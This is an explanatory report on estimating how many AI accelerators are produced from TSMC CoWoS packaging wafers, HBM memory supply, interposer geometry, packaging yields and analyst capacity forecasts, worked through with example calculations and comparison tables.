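# Estimating AI accelerator production from packaging and memory supply data

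## What is being counted, and why must it be estimated?

An AI accelerator is a processor designed for the arithmetic that neural networks require. Data centers install accelerators by the hundred thousand to train and run AI models. The American company Nvidia sells the most. Google, Amazon and AMD also design their own, as do Huawei and Cambricon in China. The number made each year matters to people who forecast the growth of AI and to governments that restrict chip exports. No company or government publishes a full count, so analysts estimate it. Some work from the supply of silicon, memory and assembly work, which every accelerator needs and only a few factories can provide. Others work from chip sellers' revenue.

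The unit counted here is the finished package, which a server builder mounts on a board. Nvidia has counted differently. Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, announced that the company had shipped six million Blackwell-generation GPUs (its name for its accelerators) through October 2025, excluding China. Epoch AI, a research group that compiles public data on AI hardware, points out that Huang was counting pieces of silicon. Each package contains two, so the number of accelerators was three million.

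### Inside a B200

Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip that first shipped in late 2024, shows what goes into one package. The Taiwanese contract manufacturer TSMC prints many copies of a circuit on a disc of silicon called a logic wafer, which is then cut into separate dies. The B200 has two compute dies, which do the calculating. *NVIDIA Blackwell B200 High Performance Interconnect and Packaging Analysis* (2025), from the chip teardown firm TechInsights, describes both as nearly as large as a lithography machine can print in one exposure. TSMC makes them on a 4-nanometer process, or node. A smaller number generally means a newer node with denser circuits.

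Eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sit beside the compute dies, four to each die, according to AnandTech's *NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture and B200/B100 Accelerators Announced*. In the unit that TechInsights (2025) examined, every stack came from the Korean manufacturer SK Hynix and held eight memory dies on top of a controller die. Two compute dies therefore come with 64 memory dies and eight controller dies. The other two HBM suppliers are Samsung and Micron.

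The memory has to sit very close to the compute dies and connect to them through far more wires than an ordinary circuit board could carry. An interposer, a thin wiring layer under both, provides those connections. TSMC mounts the dies and memory stacks on the interposer, and the interposer on a base, using a process called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). The B200 uses a variant, CoWoS-L, in which small silicon bridges carry the densest wiring. TSMC does much of this work on whole wafers of interposers before cutting them apart, so the industry measures packaging in wafers per month, even though the product is a package. The number of packages that fit on a wafer depends mainly on the size of the interposer.

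These steps take months. Epoch AI assumes that TSMC fabricates the logic dies about 16 weeks before an accelerator ships and packages them about eight weeks before, when the memory is already available. An accelerator that ships in mid-January would therefore use logic dies made the previous September and packaged in November.

### The smallest quotient

A B200 with seven memory stacks is not a B200, and a spare compute die cannot stand in for the missing stack. So the number of accelerators that a given supply of parts can support is the smallest of three quotients, each the supply of one input divided by the amount that one accelerator needs, after losses. For a single product:

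accelerators = y × min(D ÷ d, H ÷ h, W ÷ w)

D is the number of compute dies that pass testing, and d is the number per accelerator. H and h are the corresponding numbers for memory stacks. W is the number of packaging wafers, and w is the fraction of a wafer that one package takes up. The packaging yield, y, is the share of assembled packages that work. It multiplies everything because the dies and memory in a failed package are generally lost. D and H already exclude losses at earlier steps because they count only good parts.

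Suppose a manufacturer of a B200-like chip has the following supplies for a year. The numbers are invented.

| Input | Good units available | Needed per accelerator | Accelerators supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute dies | 1,000,000 | 2 | 500,000 |
| HBM stacks | 3,000,000 | 8 | 375,000 |
| Packaging wafers | 30,000 | 1/15 | 450,000 |

Memory is the binding constraint. The manufacturer has enough memory to start 375,000 packages, and at a packaging yield of 96% it finishes 360,000, with 250,000 good compute dies left in storage. Doubling the supply of dies would not increase that year's output. Having 10% more memory would raise output by 10%, to 396,000, but 30% more would raise it only to 432,000, because packaging capacity would then be the limit.

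An analyst who knew the exact packaging supply but nothing about memory would have estimated output at 432,000, which is 20% too high. An estimate based on one component gives an upper limit on output, and it equals actual output only if that component is the one limiting production.

Stockpiles and product mix both complicate the arithmetic. Parts left over from one year can be used in the next, so accelerator output can exceed what current component production would allow. Different products also use the same parts in different amounts. Nvidia's H200 is largely an H100 with more memory, 141 gigabytes instead of 80, so the memory for 1,000 H100s equips only about 570 H200s. Estimating accelerator output from the world's memory supply therefore requires knowing, or guessing, the mix of products.

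The input that limits production also changes over time. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together took over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM supply in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic. This suggests that packaging and memory held production back. A chip designer short of logic wafers can outbid a maker of smartphone processors for them, but CoWoS and HBM had few other buyers to outbid. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) identifies packaging as the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, and memory after that. Logic was less of a constraint throughout, though Epoch AI expects it to tighten as accelerators move to 3-nanometer wafers. Packaging later tightened again. In July 2026, TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, told analysts that it was so tight that it was limiting customers' growth.

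### What the companies disclose

Wei made that remark on TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), which is typical of what the most important supplier does and does not disclose. TSMC reports each node's share of its wafer revenue, which that quarter was 3% for 2-nanometer wafers, 30% for 3-nanometer, 33% for 5-nanometer and 11% for 7-nanometer. *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* (郑, 2026) gives the next quarter's shares as 8%, 33%, 28% and 10%. Dividing node revenue by an estimated price per wafer gives a rough wafer count. Because TSMC has about 90% of the world's advanced capacity, that count is close to a world total, but it does not separate accelerators from phone chips made on the same node.

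Packaging estimates have no such starting point, because TSMC does not publish its CoWoS capacity. Its capital budget also combines packaging with testing, mask making and "others". Together these account for 10% to 20% of the $60 billion to $64 billion budgeted for 2026, or between $6 billion and nearly $13 billion. When a Goldman Sachs analyst asked for the packaging figure alone, Wei replied that the money goes to whichever tools are in short supply, which had recently come to include testers. Another analyst asked whether demand for the most advanced wafers exceeded supply by 30% to 50% or by more, and Wei said the gap was very big but declined to give a number.

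Memory makers report HBM sales irregularly and mostly in dollars. Epoch AI builds on Micron's figures for the whole HBM market, which were $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025. HBM generally costs $10 to $20 per gigabyte, so $35 billion buys between 1.75 and 3.5 billion gigabytes. An analyst who starts from the dollar figure therefore needs good price data for the memory quotient to be very useful.

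Chip designers differ in how much they disclose about production. Nvidia reports revenue every quarter (it put its data center revenue at $107.6 billion in November 2026) but gives unit totals only occasionally, as when Huang gave the Blackwell figure along with one of four million for the earlier Hopper generation. AMD does not regularly separate its accelerators from its server processors. Google does not disclose how many TPUs, its accelerators, it has made. Amazon announced in February 2026 that over 1.4 million of its Trainium2 chips had "landed". Cambricon, which is listed in Shanghai, publishes exact unit totals in its annual report, but they combine data center accelerators with small, cheap chips. Huawei discloses almost nothing, and outside estimates of its 2025 output differ several-fold.

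### Counting from parts and counting from revenue

A bottom-up estimate applies the smallest-quotient rule, or some part of it, to component supply. For example, Morgan Stanley forecast in February 2025 that TSMC would produce about 1.1 million Trainium2 chips that year, based on the CoWoS wafers allocated to Amazon. A top-down estimate divides a seller's revenue by a price. Reuters reported analysts' estimates that Nvidia sold about a million H20s, a weakened chip for the Chinese market, for over $12 billion in 2024, which implies a price of roughly $12,000 each. Epoch AI allows for an average price between $10,000 and $15,000 that year. At those prices, $12 billion in revenue implies sales of between 800,000 and 1.2 million chips.

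The main reason to use both methods is that their errors have different sources. Top-down counts are less reliable when a company sells several generations at once or bundles chips into whole servers. Bottom-up counts depend on yields and allocations that suppliers keep secret, and sometimes on customers' statements of what they intend to buy. Wei advised against adding up those statements, saying he believed each customer was telling him the truth but that the statements taken together were not true.

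### Capacity, production, shipments and sales

Published figures for "output" may refer to any of four quantities. Capacity is the amount a factory could process if its equipment were fully used. Production is the amount the factory finished. Shipments are the goods that left for a customer, and sales are the amount the seller booked as revenue.

Reading capacity as production is an easy mistake, and a large one when capacity is growing fast. Epoch AI's benchmarks put CoWoS capacity at 65,000 to 75,000 wafers per month at the end of 2025. Twelve months at 70,000 comes to 840,000 wafers. But capacity had been only 35,000 to 40,000 a month at the start of the year, and when Epoch AI traces the rise month by month and allows for the eight-week lag, it arrives at 580,000 to 625,000 wafers for the accelerators of 2025. The shortcut overshoots by at least a third. (The lower figure is still capacity.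 It equals production only if the lines ran full.)

Production and sales differ whenever stock builds up or runs down. Cambricon's annual report lists 127,673 units produced in 2025 and 117,436 sold. The growth rates in the same report imply that the company sold more than it made in 2024, about 39,000 units against 25,000. Epoch AI attributes the 2024 gap to the company's small chips, but both totals cover every product line, so sales from older stock seem at least as likely an explanation.

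A company that designs chips for its own data centers may have no sale to record, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts accelerators "sold or shipped". Amazon's word "landed" could mean that the chips were running or only that they had been delivered. Sources also differ in how they assign chips to time periods. Nvidia's fiscal year ends in January, and Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* assigns each part to the quarter in which a manufacturer used it, not the quarter in which someone bought the finished chip.

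### Who makes the estimates

Epoch AI is the most open of the main estimators. Its component data are free to download and cover Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon from the start of 2024 to the end of 2025. Its sales data also cover Huawei and Cambricon. It gives ranges for many of its results and publishes its assumptions, so an outsider can change a yield or a price and see how the total changes.

To add up chips of different speeds, Epoch AI uses the H100-equivalent, a unit of computing power equal to one Nvidia H100. A chip's value in this unit is its top speed rating for numbers of 8 bits or more, divided by the H100's. A Trainium2 is worth about two-thirds of a unit, and Cambricon's Siyuan 590 about a quarter. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the cumulative world total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents.

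SemiAnalysis, a research and consulting firm, goes into much more detail, but most of it is available only to paying customers. The firm's *Accelerator & HBM Model* is a quarterly workbook covering 22 vendors and more than 85 products. The firm counts units of each product twice, once from wafer starts, packaging bookings and memory build plans, and once from actual shipments, then reconciles the two counts. Its newsletter subscription does not include the workbook, so the public sees the numbers mainly in articles and charts, without the calculations behind them.

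Investment banks such as Morgan Stanley, Goldman Sachs and HSBC write for clients, and their estimates usually reach everyone else as a single number in a news story. TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm, sells reports and also runs a free news service that often repeats other people's figures. In April 2026, TrendForce's *TSMC Says CoWoS Offers Industry’s Largest Packaging Amid Intel EMIB Rivalry* (2026) gave expected CoWoS capacity as 115,000 to 140,000 wafers per month. The range came from the Taiwanese outlet TechNews, which got it from unnamed institutional investors. DigiTimes, a Taiwanese trade newspaper, relies on anonymous industry contacts. Chen (2026), in *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand*, attributes a reading of TSMC's October earnings call to unnamed "supply chain sources". Such sources may well be knowledgeable, but readers cannot tell whether they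 are, for example, packaging engineers or brokers.

The estimators also aren't independent of one another. Epoch AI takes its CoWoS benchmarks from TrendForce and the industry site SemiWiki because TSMC publishes nothing better. Two published capacity figures may therefore agree only because both come from the same person.

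## How does a number of CoWoS wafers become a number of accelerators?

Converting packaging wafers into accelerators takes one multiplication:

accelerators = wafers × packages per wafer × packaging yield

At 14 packages per wafer and a 95% yield, 10,000 wafers are enough for 133,000 accelerators. Like any estimate based on a single component, this is an upper limit, reached only if packaging is the binding constraint.

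Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses the same equation in reverse, dividing the number of accelerators a company made by packages per wafer and yield to find how many wafers it used. A wrong value for packages per wafer therefore makes one kind of estimate too high and the other too low. An analyst who assumes 16 packages per wafer when the real number is 12 gets a third too many accelerators from a known number of wafers, or a quarter too few wafers from a known number of accelerators. TSMC and the chip designers publish neither packages per wafer nor yield, so analysts have to estimate both.

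### The size of an interposer

An interposer must have room for everything that sits on it, so its size follows from the layout of the package. Patel, Xie and Wong (2023), in *AI Capacity Constraints*, describe Nvidia's H100 as an 814 mm² compute die with six memory positions around it. In the 80-gigabyte version, five positions hold memory and a blank piece of silicon fills the sixth to support the package. (A memory estimate should therefore count five stacks, and a packaging estimate six.)

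Epoch AI allows 11 × 11 mm for each memory stack, so a column of three is 33 mm tall. A lithography machine can expose at most 26 × 33 mm at once, an area the industry calls a reticle. If the H100's die is the full 26 mm wide, it is about 31 mm tall, and a column of memory on each side makes the layout 48 mm wide. The interposer is then 33 × 48 mm, or 1,584 mm². The older A100 has the same arrangement, and Vardaman (2025), in *Trends and Infrastructure for AI*, gives its interposer as about 1,600 mm².

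The B200 needs a much larger interposer. Epoch AI puts each of its two compute dies at about 800 mm². Two dies 26 mm wide take up 52 mm side by side, which leaves space for four memory stacks along each long edge. The other dimension is 31 mm of die plus 22 mm of memory, or about 54 mm with a small allowance for gaps. An interposer of 52 × 54 mm has an area of 2,808 mm². This illustrative calculation uses rounded dimensions, but the result is close to the published figure. 3DTested's *TSMC mulls massive 1,000W-class multi-chiplet processors* gives 2,831 mm² as the largest interposer TSMC then offered and lists the B200 among the products using it.

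The number of accelerators that fit on a wafer depends on the size of the interposer, not the finished package. Vardaman, a packaging consultant, lists Blackwell's package as 70 × 76 mm, but that is the size of the base under the interposer and nearly twice the interposer's area. Products with similar names can also have interposers of different sizes. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shifts to CoWoS-L packaging for Blackwell GPU production ramp-up*, Nvidia was reportedly working on a B200A with one compute die and four memory stacks. Its interposer would have been about half the size of a B200's, so more than twice as many would have fitted on a wafer.

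### Rectangles on a disc

A CoWoS wafer is 300 mm across. For logic wafers, Epoch AI leaves out the outermost 3 mm, and the same margin here leaves a usable disc 294 mm in diameter, with an area of about 67,900 mm². Dividing that by 2,808 gives 24, but many of those 24 rectangles would hang over the edge. A common approximation subtracts them:

packages per wafer ≈ πd² ÷ 4S − πd ÷ √(2S)

d is the usable diameter and S is the area of one interposer. The first term is the wafer's usable area divided by S. The second term is roughly the number of interposers that the edge cuts through, calculated by dividing the circumference of the usable area by the diagonal of a square of area S. For the 52 × 54 mm interposer, the formula gives 24.2 − 12.3, or about 12 interposers per wafer.

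Drawing the interposers on the wafer gives a more accurate count than the approximation, which was a quarter too low. A saw cuts in straight lines across the whole wafer, so the interposers have to line up in both directions. Five rows of two, four, four, four and two fit, for a total of 16. The outermost corners lie 144.7 mm from the center, within the 147 mm limit.

The two methods would agree to within a percent or two for a phone chip, because hundreds of small rectangles fill a disc about equally well wherever the grid starts. When only a dozen or so large rectangles fit, the count depends on the grid's position, and a manufacturer can choose the best position. The formula doesn't account for this choice. Its edge correction also grows with interposer size, from 38% of the area ratio for an H100-sized interposer to 66% for one of 5.5 reticles, the size Vardaman expected for Nvidia's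 Rubin Ultra.

| Interposer | Area | Approximation | Aligned grid | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33 × 48 mm | 1,584 mm² | 26 | 31 | 19% |
| 52 × 54 mm | 2,808 mm² | 12 | 16 | 33% |
| 68.7 × 68.7 mm (5.5 reticles) | 4,719 mm² | 5 | 9 | 80% |

With large interposers, a small change in size can also change the count sharply. Nine of the 5.5-reticle squares barely fit in a three-by-three block. If each square's sides were a millimeter longer, the block would extend past the usable area and the best grid would hold eight, so a 3% increase in area would reduce output by 11%. A real wafer also needs lanes for the saw, and possibly a wider margin, so actual counts may be lower than these grid counts, which consider only geometry.

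### The values analysts use

*AI Supply Chain*, a Morgan Stanley note from May 2026 (Chan, Yen and colleagues, 2026), has the fullest public set of values. It lists the number of wafers each product is expected to receive and the number of chips per wafer. The table below gives these values, and also uses the H200's value for the H100 and the B300's for the B200 because the chips in each pair have the same layout.

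| Accelerator | Compute dies | HBM positions | Packages per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1 × 814 mm² | 6 | 27 (from the H200) |
| Nvidia H200 | 1 × 814 mm² | 6 | 27 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2 × about 800 mm² | 8 | 14 (from the B300) |
| Nvidia B300 | 2 × 850 mm² | 8 | 14 |
| Nvidia Rubin R200 | 2 × 850 mm² | 8 | 8 |
| Google TPU v7p | 2 × 700 mm² | 8 | 16 |
| Google TPU v8i | 2 × 800 mm² | 8 | 12 |
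| Google TPU v8t | 2 × 800 mm² | 6 | 20 |
| AMD MI300 and MI350 | 8 × 110 mm² | 8 | 12 |
| AMD MI400 | 8 × 110 mm² | 12 | 10 |
| Amazon Trainium3 | 2 × 700 mm² | 4 | 17 |

Most of these values are closer to the formula's result than to the grid's. The H200's 27 is almost exactly what the formula gives. Vardaman measures the MI300's interposer at about 60 × 50 mm. For that size, the formula gives 11 per wafer and a grid gives 16, while Morgan Stanley uses 12. The B300's 14 is halfway between the results of the two methods.

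Some of the values are hard to reconcile. The TPU v8t has larger compute dies than Trainium3 and two more memory stacks, yet the bank assumes 20 packages per wafer for the TPU v8t and only 17 for Trainium3. The table lists the same dies and stacks for Rubin as for the B300, but little more than half as many packages per wafer. Other silicon on the interposer could explain both cases.

Uncertainty in the number of interposers per wafer matters most for Rubin, because Nvidia is moving production to it. The approximation gives eight per wafer for an interposer of about 3,600 mm². If that interposer were a square with 60 mm sides, an aligned grid would hold 12, in rows of two, four, four and two. Using 12 instead of eight raises estimated Rubin output by half for the same number of wafers.

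It is also unclear whether the bank's values already allow for failures. Chan and colleagues multiply 390,000 wafers by 14 to get 5.46 million B300s, and don't apply a separate yield. The 14 could be the number of working packages from a wafer that has room for 16, or an estimate of how many fit on a wafer before losses. In the first case, an analyst who applied a packaging yield of 95% would subtract failures twice.

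Comparing wafer totals gives a partial check on Epoch AI's figures for packages per wafer. Working backward from unit sales, Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia used 187,000 wafers in 2024 and AMD used 55,000 in 2025. JPMorgan's totals are 192,000 and 52,000. If Epoch AI's packages per wafer were far off, its totals should differ more from JPMorgan's, unless errors in its unit counts compensated or JPMorgan made the same mistake. The gap is wider for Google's TPUs in 2025, with 81,000 wafers from Epoch AI and 96,000 from JPMorgan. JPMorgan counts TPU demand under Broadcom, which helps Google design TPUs and also works on chips for other companies.

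### Larger packages, fewer accelerators

A company that used 100,000 wafers for H200s would get 2.7 million packages, before losses. If it doubled its supply to 200,000 wafers and switched to B300s, it would get 2.8 million, an increase of 4%. If it then moved all 200,000 wafers to Rubin, the count would fall to 1.6 million.

The buyer of those B300s is still much better off, because each one has two compute dies. Counted in dies, output in this example goes from 2.7 million to 5.6 million and then to 3.2 million. So most of the fall in packages per wafer from the H200 to the B300 comes from putting two compute dies in each package instead of one. From the B300 to Rubin, the number of dies per package stays at two, but each package takes up more of the wafer. Whether the extra area is worthwhile depends on how much faster Rubin is.

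In mid-2025, DIGITIMES expected demand for CoWoS and similar processes to stay strong in 2026, despite the US ban on chip exports to China and slower growth in Nvidia's shipments of high-end chips. This was partly because Rubin uses more wafer area than Blackwell. A forecaster who converted wafers to accelerators at Blackwell's rate would have predicted many more accelerators than Nvidia planned to make.

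The conversion is also harder when a design is not yet final. Vardaman expected Rubin Ultra to have 12 memory stacks. According to later market rumors, it would have four compute dies and 16 stacks. In April 2026, TrendForce relayed a report in Taiwan's Commercial Times that production planning remained focused on two dies. Either version would count as one accelerator, but a four-die package would take up much more of a wafer than a two-die package.

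Interposers are likely to keep growing. Wallstreetcn's *谁在抢CoWoS？* puts volume production of a 14-reticle version with 20 memory stacks in 2028. It would cover about 12,000 mm². An aligned grid would fit at most three on a wafer, or two if the interposer is square, although dividing the wafer's area by the interposer's gives five. Much of the wafer would be wasted at the edge. TSMC is developing CoPoS, a process that replaces the round wafer with a rectangular panel, and Wallstreetcn expects volume production in 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. After that, analysts won't be able to count some accelerators by packaging wafers and will need the size of the panel and a new set of values.

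### Packaging yield

TSMC's three variants of CoWoS differ mainly in what the interposer is made of. In CoWoS-S it is a single piece of silicon. Because it is larger than a reticle, TSMC has to print it in several exposures and stitch the patterns together. Patel and colleagues explain that this silicon is only about 100 microns thick and can crack or peel apart during processing, a risk that rises with the interposer's size. As of 2023, TSMC had not announced a CoWoS-S interposer larger than four reticles. CoWoS-R replaces the silicon with wiring layers in an organic material, which costs less but cannot carry connections as dense. CoWoS-L, the variant used in the B200, combines organic wiring layers with silicon bridges.

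Epoch AI assumes a yield of 95% to 99% for CoWoS-S, which is a mature process, and a lower yield for CoWoS-L, which is newer and more complex. Yields for Blackwell were poor until late 2024, when a change to a mask, one of the patterns used in lithography, fixed the problem. Yields continued to improve through 2025, but Epoch AI still assumes a lower yield for CoWoS-L than for CoWoS-S.

The high CoWoS-S yields come from packages small enough for a silicon interposer, so they don't show that Nvidia chose the worse process for Blackwell. SemiAnalysis attributed Blackwell's move to CoWoS-L to size, since larger pieces of silicon are much harder to handle and yields suffer. A fair comparison would need the yield of a Blackwell-sized package on CoWoS-S, and no public figure exists for that.

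The gap between the variants has probably narrowed since. TrendForce's *Advanced Packaging* (2026) reports that TSMC, at an industry event that year, put the yield of its 5.5-reticle CoWoS consistently above 98% across several customers' AI products, and as high as 99% for some. Those interposers are much larger than TSMC had planned for CoWoS-S, so they are presumably CoWoS-L. TSMC has an interest in quoting good yields, particularly with Intel competing for the same customers, but even a true yield of 95% would lower a count of accelerators by only about 3%. The yield could be much lower for wafers from 2024, when Blackwell was new, so an analyst should use the yield for the period when TSMC packaged the chips.

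When a package fails, its compute dies and memory are lost too, because they are attached before packaging is finished. SemiAnalysis' *AI Expansion* describes the order of steps for CoWoS-S. TSMC first builds the wiring on a whole wafer of interposers. It then solders tested compute dies and memory stacks onto that wafer, fills the gaps beneath them with resin, covers everything in more resin and grinds the back of the wafer down to about 100 microns. Finally, it cuts the wafer apart and attaches each piece to a base. If an interposer cracks during grinding, the dies and memory already attached to it are lost.

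A failed B200 package wastes about $3,800 in dies and memory at Epoch AI's prices. Its 192 gigabytes of memory cost $2,880 at the central price of $15 per gigabyte. A $17,000 logic wafer holds about 62 dies of the B200's size by the approximation above. At a die yield of 60%, about 37 of them work, so a pair of good dies costs around $920. The packaging costs about another $1,200, if a CoWoS-L wafer costs $17,000, as Epoch AI assumes, and holds 14 packages. TSMC's customers therefore have a strong reason to care about the last few percentage points of packaging yield, even though those points hardly change the number of accelerators.

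### Wafers without accelerators

Some CoWoS wafers are used for chips that are not accelerators. In 2023 these chips were a small minority, mostly network chips and programmable chips. By 2026 they had become a serious source of error in accelerator estimates, because Nvidia and AMD now use CoWoS or similar processes for server CPUs, the general-purpose processors that run alongside accelerators.

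Chan and colleagues expect Nvidia to use 875,000 wafers in 2026. Of these, 90,000 go to its Vera CPU, at 23 CPUs per wafer, and 60,000 go to a category called "Spectrum/CPX", for which they count no chips. Spectrum is a line of network switches, but CPX is a version of Rubin for running AI models. Huanqiu's *瑞银报告:英伟达 2026 年 CoWoS 晶圆需求同比涨 40%*, a report on a UBS forecast, lists CPX among the products that will need CoWoS-L. If Nvidia uses CoWoS-L to make CPX in volume, counting no chips from those wafers slightly underestimates accelerator production.

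The remaining 725,000 wafers yield 9.6 million accelerators in the bank's table, or 13.2 per wafer. Divided by all 875,000 wafers, the average is 10.9. Both averages are correct, but the first counts only the wafers used for accelerators, and news stories usually give only a wafer total and a chip total. UBS's 2026 forecast of 678,000 wafers and 7.4 million GPUs also works out to 10.9 per wafer. An earlier Morgan Stanley forecast, in SemiMedia's *Nvidia expected to take 60% of CoWoS wafer supply by 2026* (2025), had 595,000 wafers and 5.4 million chips, or 9.1 per wafer, with the Vera CPU among the products using those wafers. Each average applies only to the kind of wafer total it was calculated from.

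The total at the bottom of the bank's table is also easy to mistake for a count of accelerators. It is 21.2 million chips for 2026 across all companies, including 2.1 million Vera CPUs and 2.8 million chips that do not appear in any row. The listed accelerators add up to 16.3 million.

Counting CPU wafers as accelerator wafers could roughly double an estimate of AMD's accelerator production. According to Wallstreetcn, Morgan Stanley expects AMD's demand for packaging wafers to rise from 130,000 in 2026 to 530,000 in 2027. At the MI400's rate of 10 accelerators per wafer, the 2027 total would convert to 5.3 million accelerators. But 270,000 of those wafers are for AMD's Venice CPU, enough for 6.75 million CPUs at 25 per wafer. The other 260,000 wafers could yield at most 2.6 million accelerators at the MI400's rate.

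### Accelerators without CoWoS wafers

Some accelerators are packaged without CoWoS, so a count based on CoWoS wafers misses them. In 2023 Patel and colleagues mentioned that the Chinese company Baidu had some accelerators packaged with Samsung's equivalent process. The more important alternative now is Intel's EMIB, which places silicon bridges in the base of the package and so doesn't need a full-size interposer.

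EMIB will probably have little effect on counts for 2026. TrendForce reports that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, has said the company is preparing EMIB-T, a newer version, for high-volume production to support customers in 2027. Wallstreetcn reports that Intel has already won an order to package Google's next TPU, but according to a JPMorgan forecast reposted on iTiger, EMIB-T is only under consideration for small-volume TPU projects in 2027. If the larger orders materialize, an estimate of Google's output based only on CoWoS will be too low, and the wafer data will not show that the error is growing.

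### Converting 100,000 wafers

The example below converts 100,000 wafers under two invented product mixes. The first resembles Nvidia's move from Hopper to Blackwell, and the second resembles its move from Blackwell to Rubin, with some wafers going to CPUs. The example uses Morgan Stanley's figures for packages per wafer and treats them as counts before yield losses. For yield, it uses 97% for CoWoS-S, the middle of Epoch AI's range, and assumes 95% for CoWoS-L.

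| Product | Packages per wafer | Yield | Wafers, first mix | Accelerators, first mix | Wafers, second mix | Accelerators, second mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | 27 | 97% | 60,000 | 1,571,400 | 0 | 0 |
| B300 | 14 | 95% | 40,000 | 532,000 | 40,000 | 532,000 |
| Rubin | 8 | 95% | 0 | 0 | 45,000 | 342,000 |
| Vera CPU | 23 | not needed | 0 | 0 | 15,000 | 0 |
| Total | | | 100,000 | 2,103,400 | 100,000 | 874,000 |

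The first mix produces 2.4 times as many accelerators as the second from the same number of wafers. The difference in compute dies is smaller, 2.6 million against 1.7 million. The second mix also loses 46,000 packages to failures, along with the 92,000 good compute dies and 368,000 memory stacks in them.

The estimate for the second mix is less sensitive to yield than to how many Rubins fit on a wafer and which wafers carry them, so those two assumptions deserve more of an analyst's effort. If we change one assumption at a time, raising the CoWoS-L yield from 95% to 98% adds 27,600 accelerators, or 3%. Fitting 12 Rubins on a wafer instead of eight adds 171,000, or 20%. Mistaking the Vera wafers for Rubin wafers overstates the total by 114,000.

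## How many CoWoS wafers are there, and who gets them?

TSMC publishes a growth rate for CoWoS capacity but no wafer count. TrendForce reported that the company forecast in May 2026 that capacity would grow by more than 80% a year from 2022 to 2027. At 80% a year, capacity would grow about 19-fold over the five years, from Wallstreetcn's figure of about 10,000 wafers per month in 2022 to about 190,000 in 2027. The 2022 figure is an outside estimate, as are all the other wafer counts in circulation.

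### Where the figures come from

Packaging equipment makers have some of the best information on CoWoS capacity, because TSMC has to order machines long before it can use them. Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*, gives a lead time of at least seven to nine months, so suppliers can see much of a year's expansion coming. In October 2024, TechPowerUp relayed an estimate, based on equipment orders, that capacity could reach 140,000 to 150,000 wafers per month in 2026. It reported that deliveries for 2025 were almost fully booked and that suppliers were already settling 2026 installations with TSMC.

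Equipment orders can miss capacity that TSMC gets by converting older lines. Chen and Chen describe in *CoWoS capacity utilization reportedly only 60% amid AI boom* how TSMC met the first surge of AI demand partly with machines from InFO, another packaging process that shares some equipment with CoWoS. TSMC ordered few new machines until the second surge.

Analysts also estimate capacity from factory construction. Nenni's *CoWoS Capacity Set to Skyrocket by 2026* reposts an analysis by the newsletter SEMI Vision, which estimates that TSMC's AP8 plant in Tainan has floor space for 40,000 to 50,000 wafers per month. That is an upper limit for CoWoS, since SEMI Vision expects TSMC to use some of the space for other processes. Plans for a building can change. KGI's broker note *Further upside for CoWoS capacity expansion* (2026) raised its forecast for the end of 2027 from 155,000 to 170,000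 wafers per month because the firm's checks suggested that TSMC would give CoWoS part of a building in Chiayi intended for SoIC, a process for stacking dies.

Banks survey the supply chain and fit the answers into their own models. According to Deep News' *Morgan Stanley Raises TSMC's CoWoS Capacity Forecast* (2025), the bank raised its estimate of CoWoS capacity in late 2026 from 100,000 wafers to at least 120,000 to 130,000, the amount required to keep up with 3-nanometer chip production. The new figure was partly an estimate of how much capacity TSMC would need, which may differ from how much it would build.

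Many reports repeat one source. The following three, for example, provide only one estimate. On July 10, 2026, Chen's article in DigiTimes attributed a 2027 figure of at least 200,000 wafers per month to "market chatter". The Chinese finance portal Eastmoney (东方财富网) repeated the figure the same day in *消息称台积电CoWoS 2027年月产能目标至少20万片* (2026), crediting DigiTimes's Taiwanese edition by way of a Shanghai newswire. AI Gossip (2026) also posted it, labeled as a rumor.

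Epoch AI's year-end ranges for 2023 to 2026 match the list in Nenni's December 2024 post, so its range for the end of 2025, 65,000 to 75,000, began as a forecast. Chen and Chen gave the same range in August 2025, but they may have been repeating the forecast rather than confirming it. The July 2026 report provides better support, because equipment makers looking back put 2025 at 70,000.

### Capacity at the end of each year

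The reports roughly agree on past years. Capacity was 13,000 to 16,000 wafers per month at the end of 2023, 35,000 to 40,000 at the end of 2024 and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025.

Forecasts for the end of 2026 have varied much more. In August 2024, Chen and Shen's *TSMC to see CoWoS production capacity reach 60,000 wafers in 2025* gave 70,000 to 80,000. In December 2024, TrendForce's *TSMC Ramps up CoWoS Capacity across Taiwan* (2024) relayed a forecast of 90,000, based on plants then under construction. Early in 2026, Deep News' *JPMorgan Raises TPU Forecast Again on CoWoS Capacity Support* (2026) gave JPMorgan's forecast as 115,000, and Zeng (2026), of the research firm IDC, gave TSMC's target as 125,000. By July, equipment makers had raised their forecasts from 110,000 to 130,000. The bank Mizuho had raised its forecast from 120,000 to 140,000, according to TechNews 科技新報's *對手看不到車尾燈！外資瑞穗證券上修台積電先進製程與先進封裝產能*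 (2026).

| Date of report | Forecast for end of 2026 (wafers per month) | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 70,000–80,000 | Chen and Shen |
| October 2024 | up to 140,000–150,000 | TechPowerUp |
| December 2024 | 90,000 | TrendForce |
| December 2024 | 90,000–110,000 | Nenni |
| June 2025 | 88,000 | DIGITIMES |
| August 2025 | about 100,000 | Chen and Chen |
| November 2025 | at least 120,000–130,000 | Deep News |
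| January 2026 | 115,000 | Deep News |
| March 2026 | 125,000 | Zeng |
| July 2026 | 130,000 | 东方财富网 |
| July 2026 | 140,000 | TechNews 科技新報 |

Forecasts made more than a year ahead ranged from 70,000 to 150,000, so they were of little use for estimating the number of accelerators. Those made in 2026 are within about 20% of each other. By then TSMC must have ordered most of the machines it would run that year.

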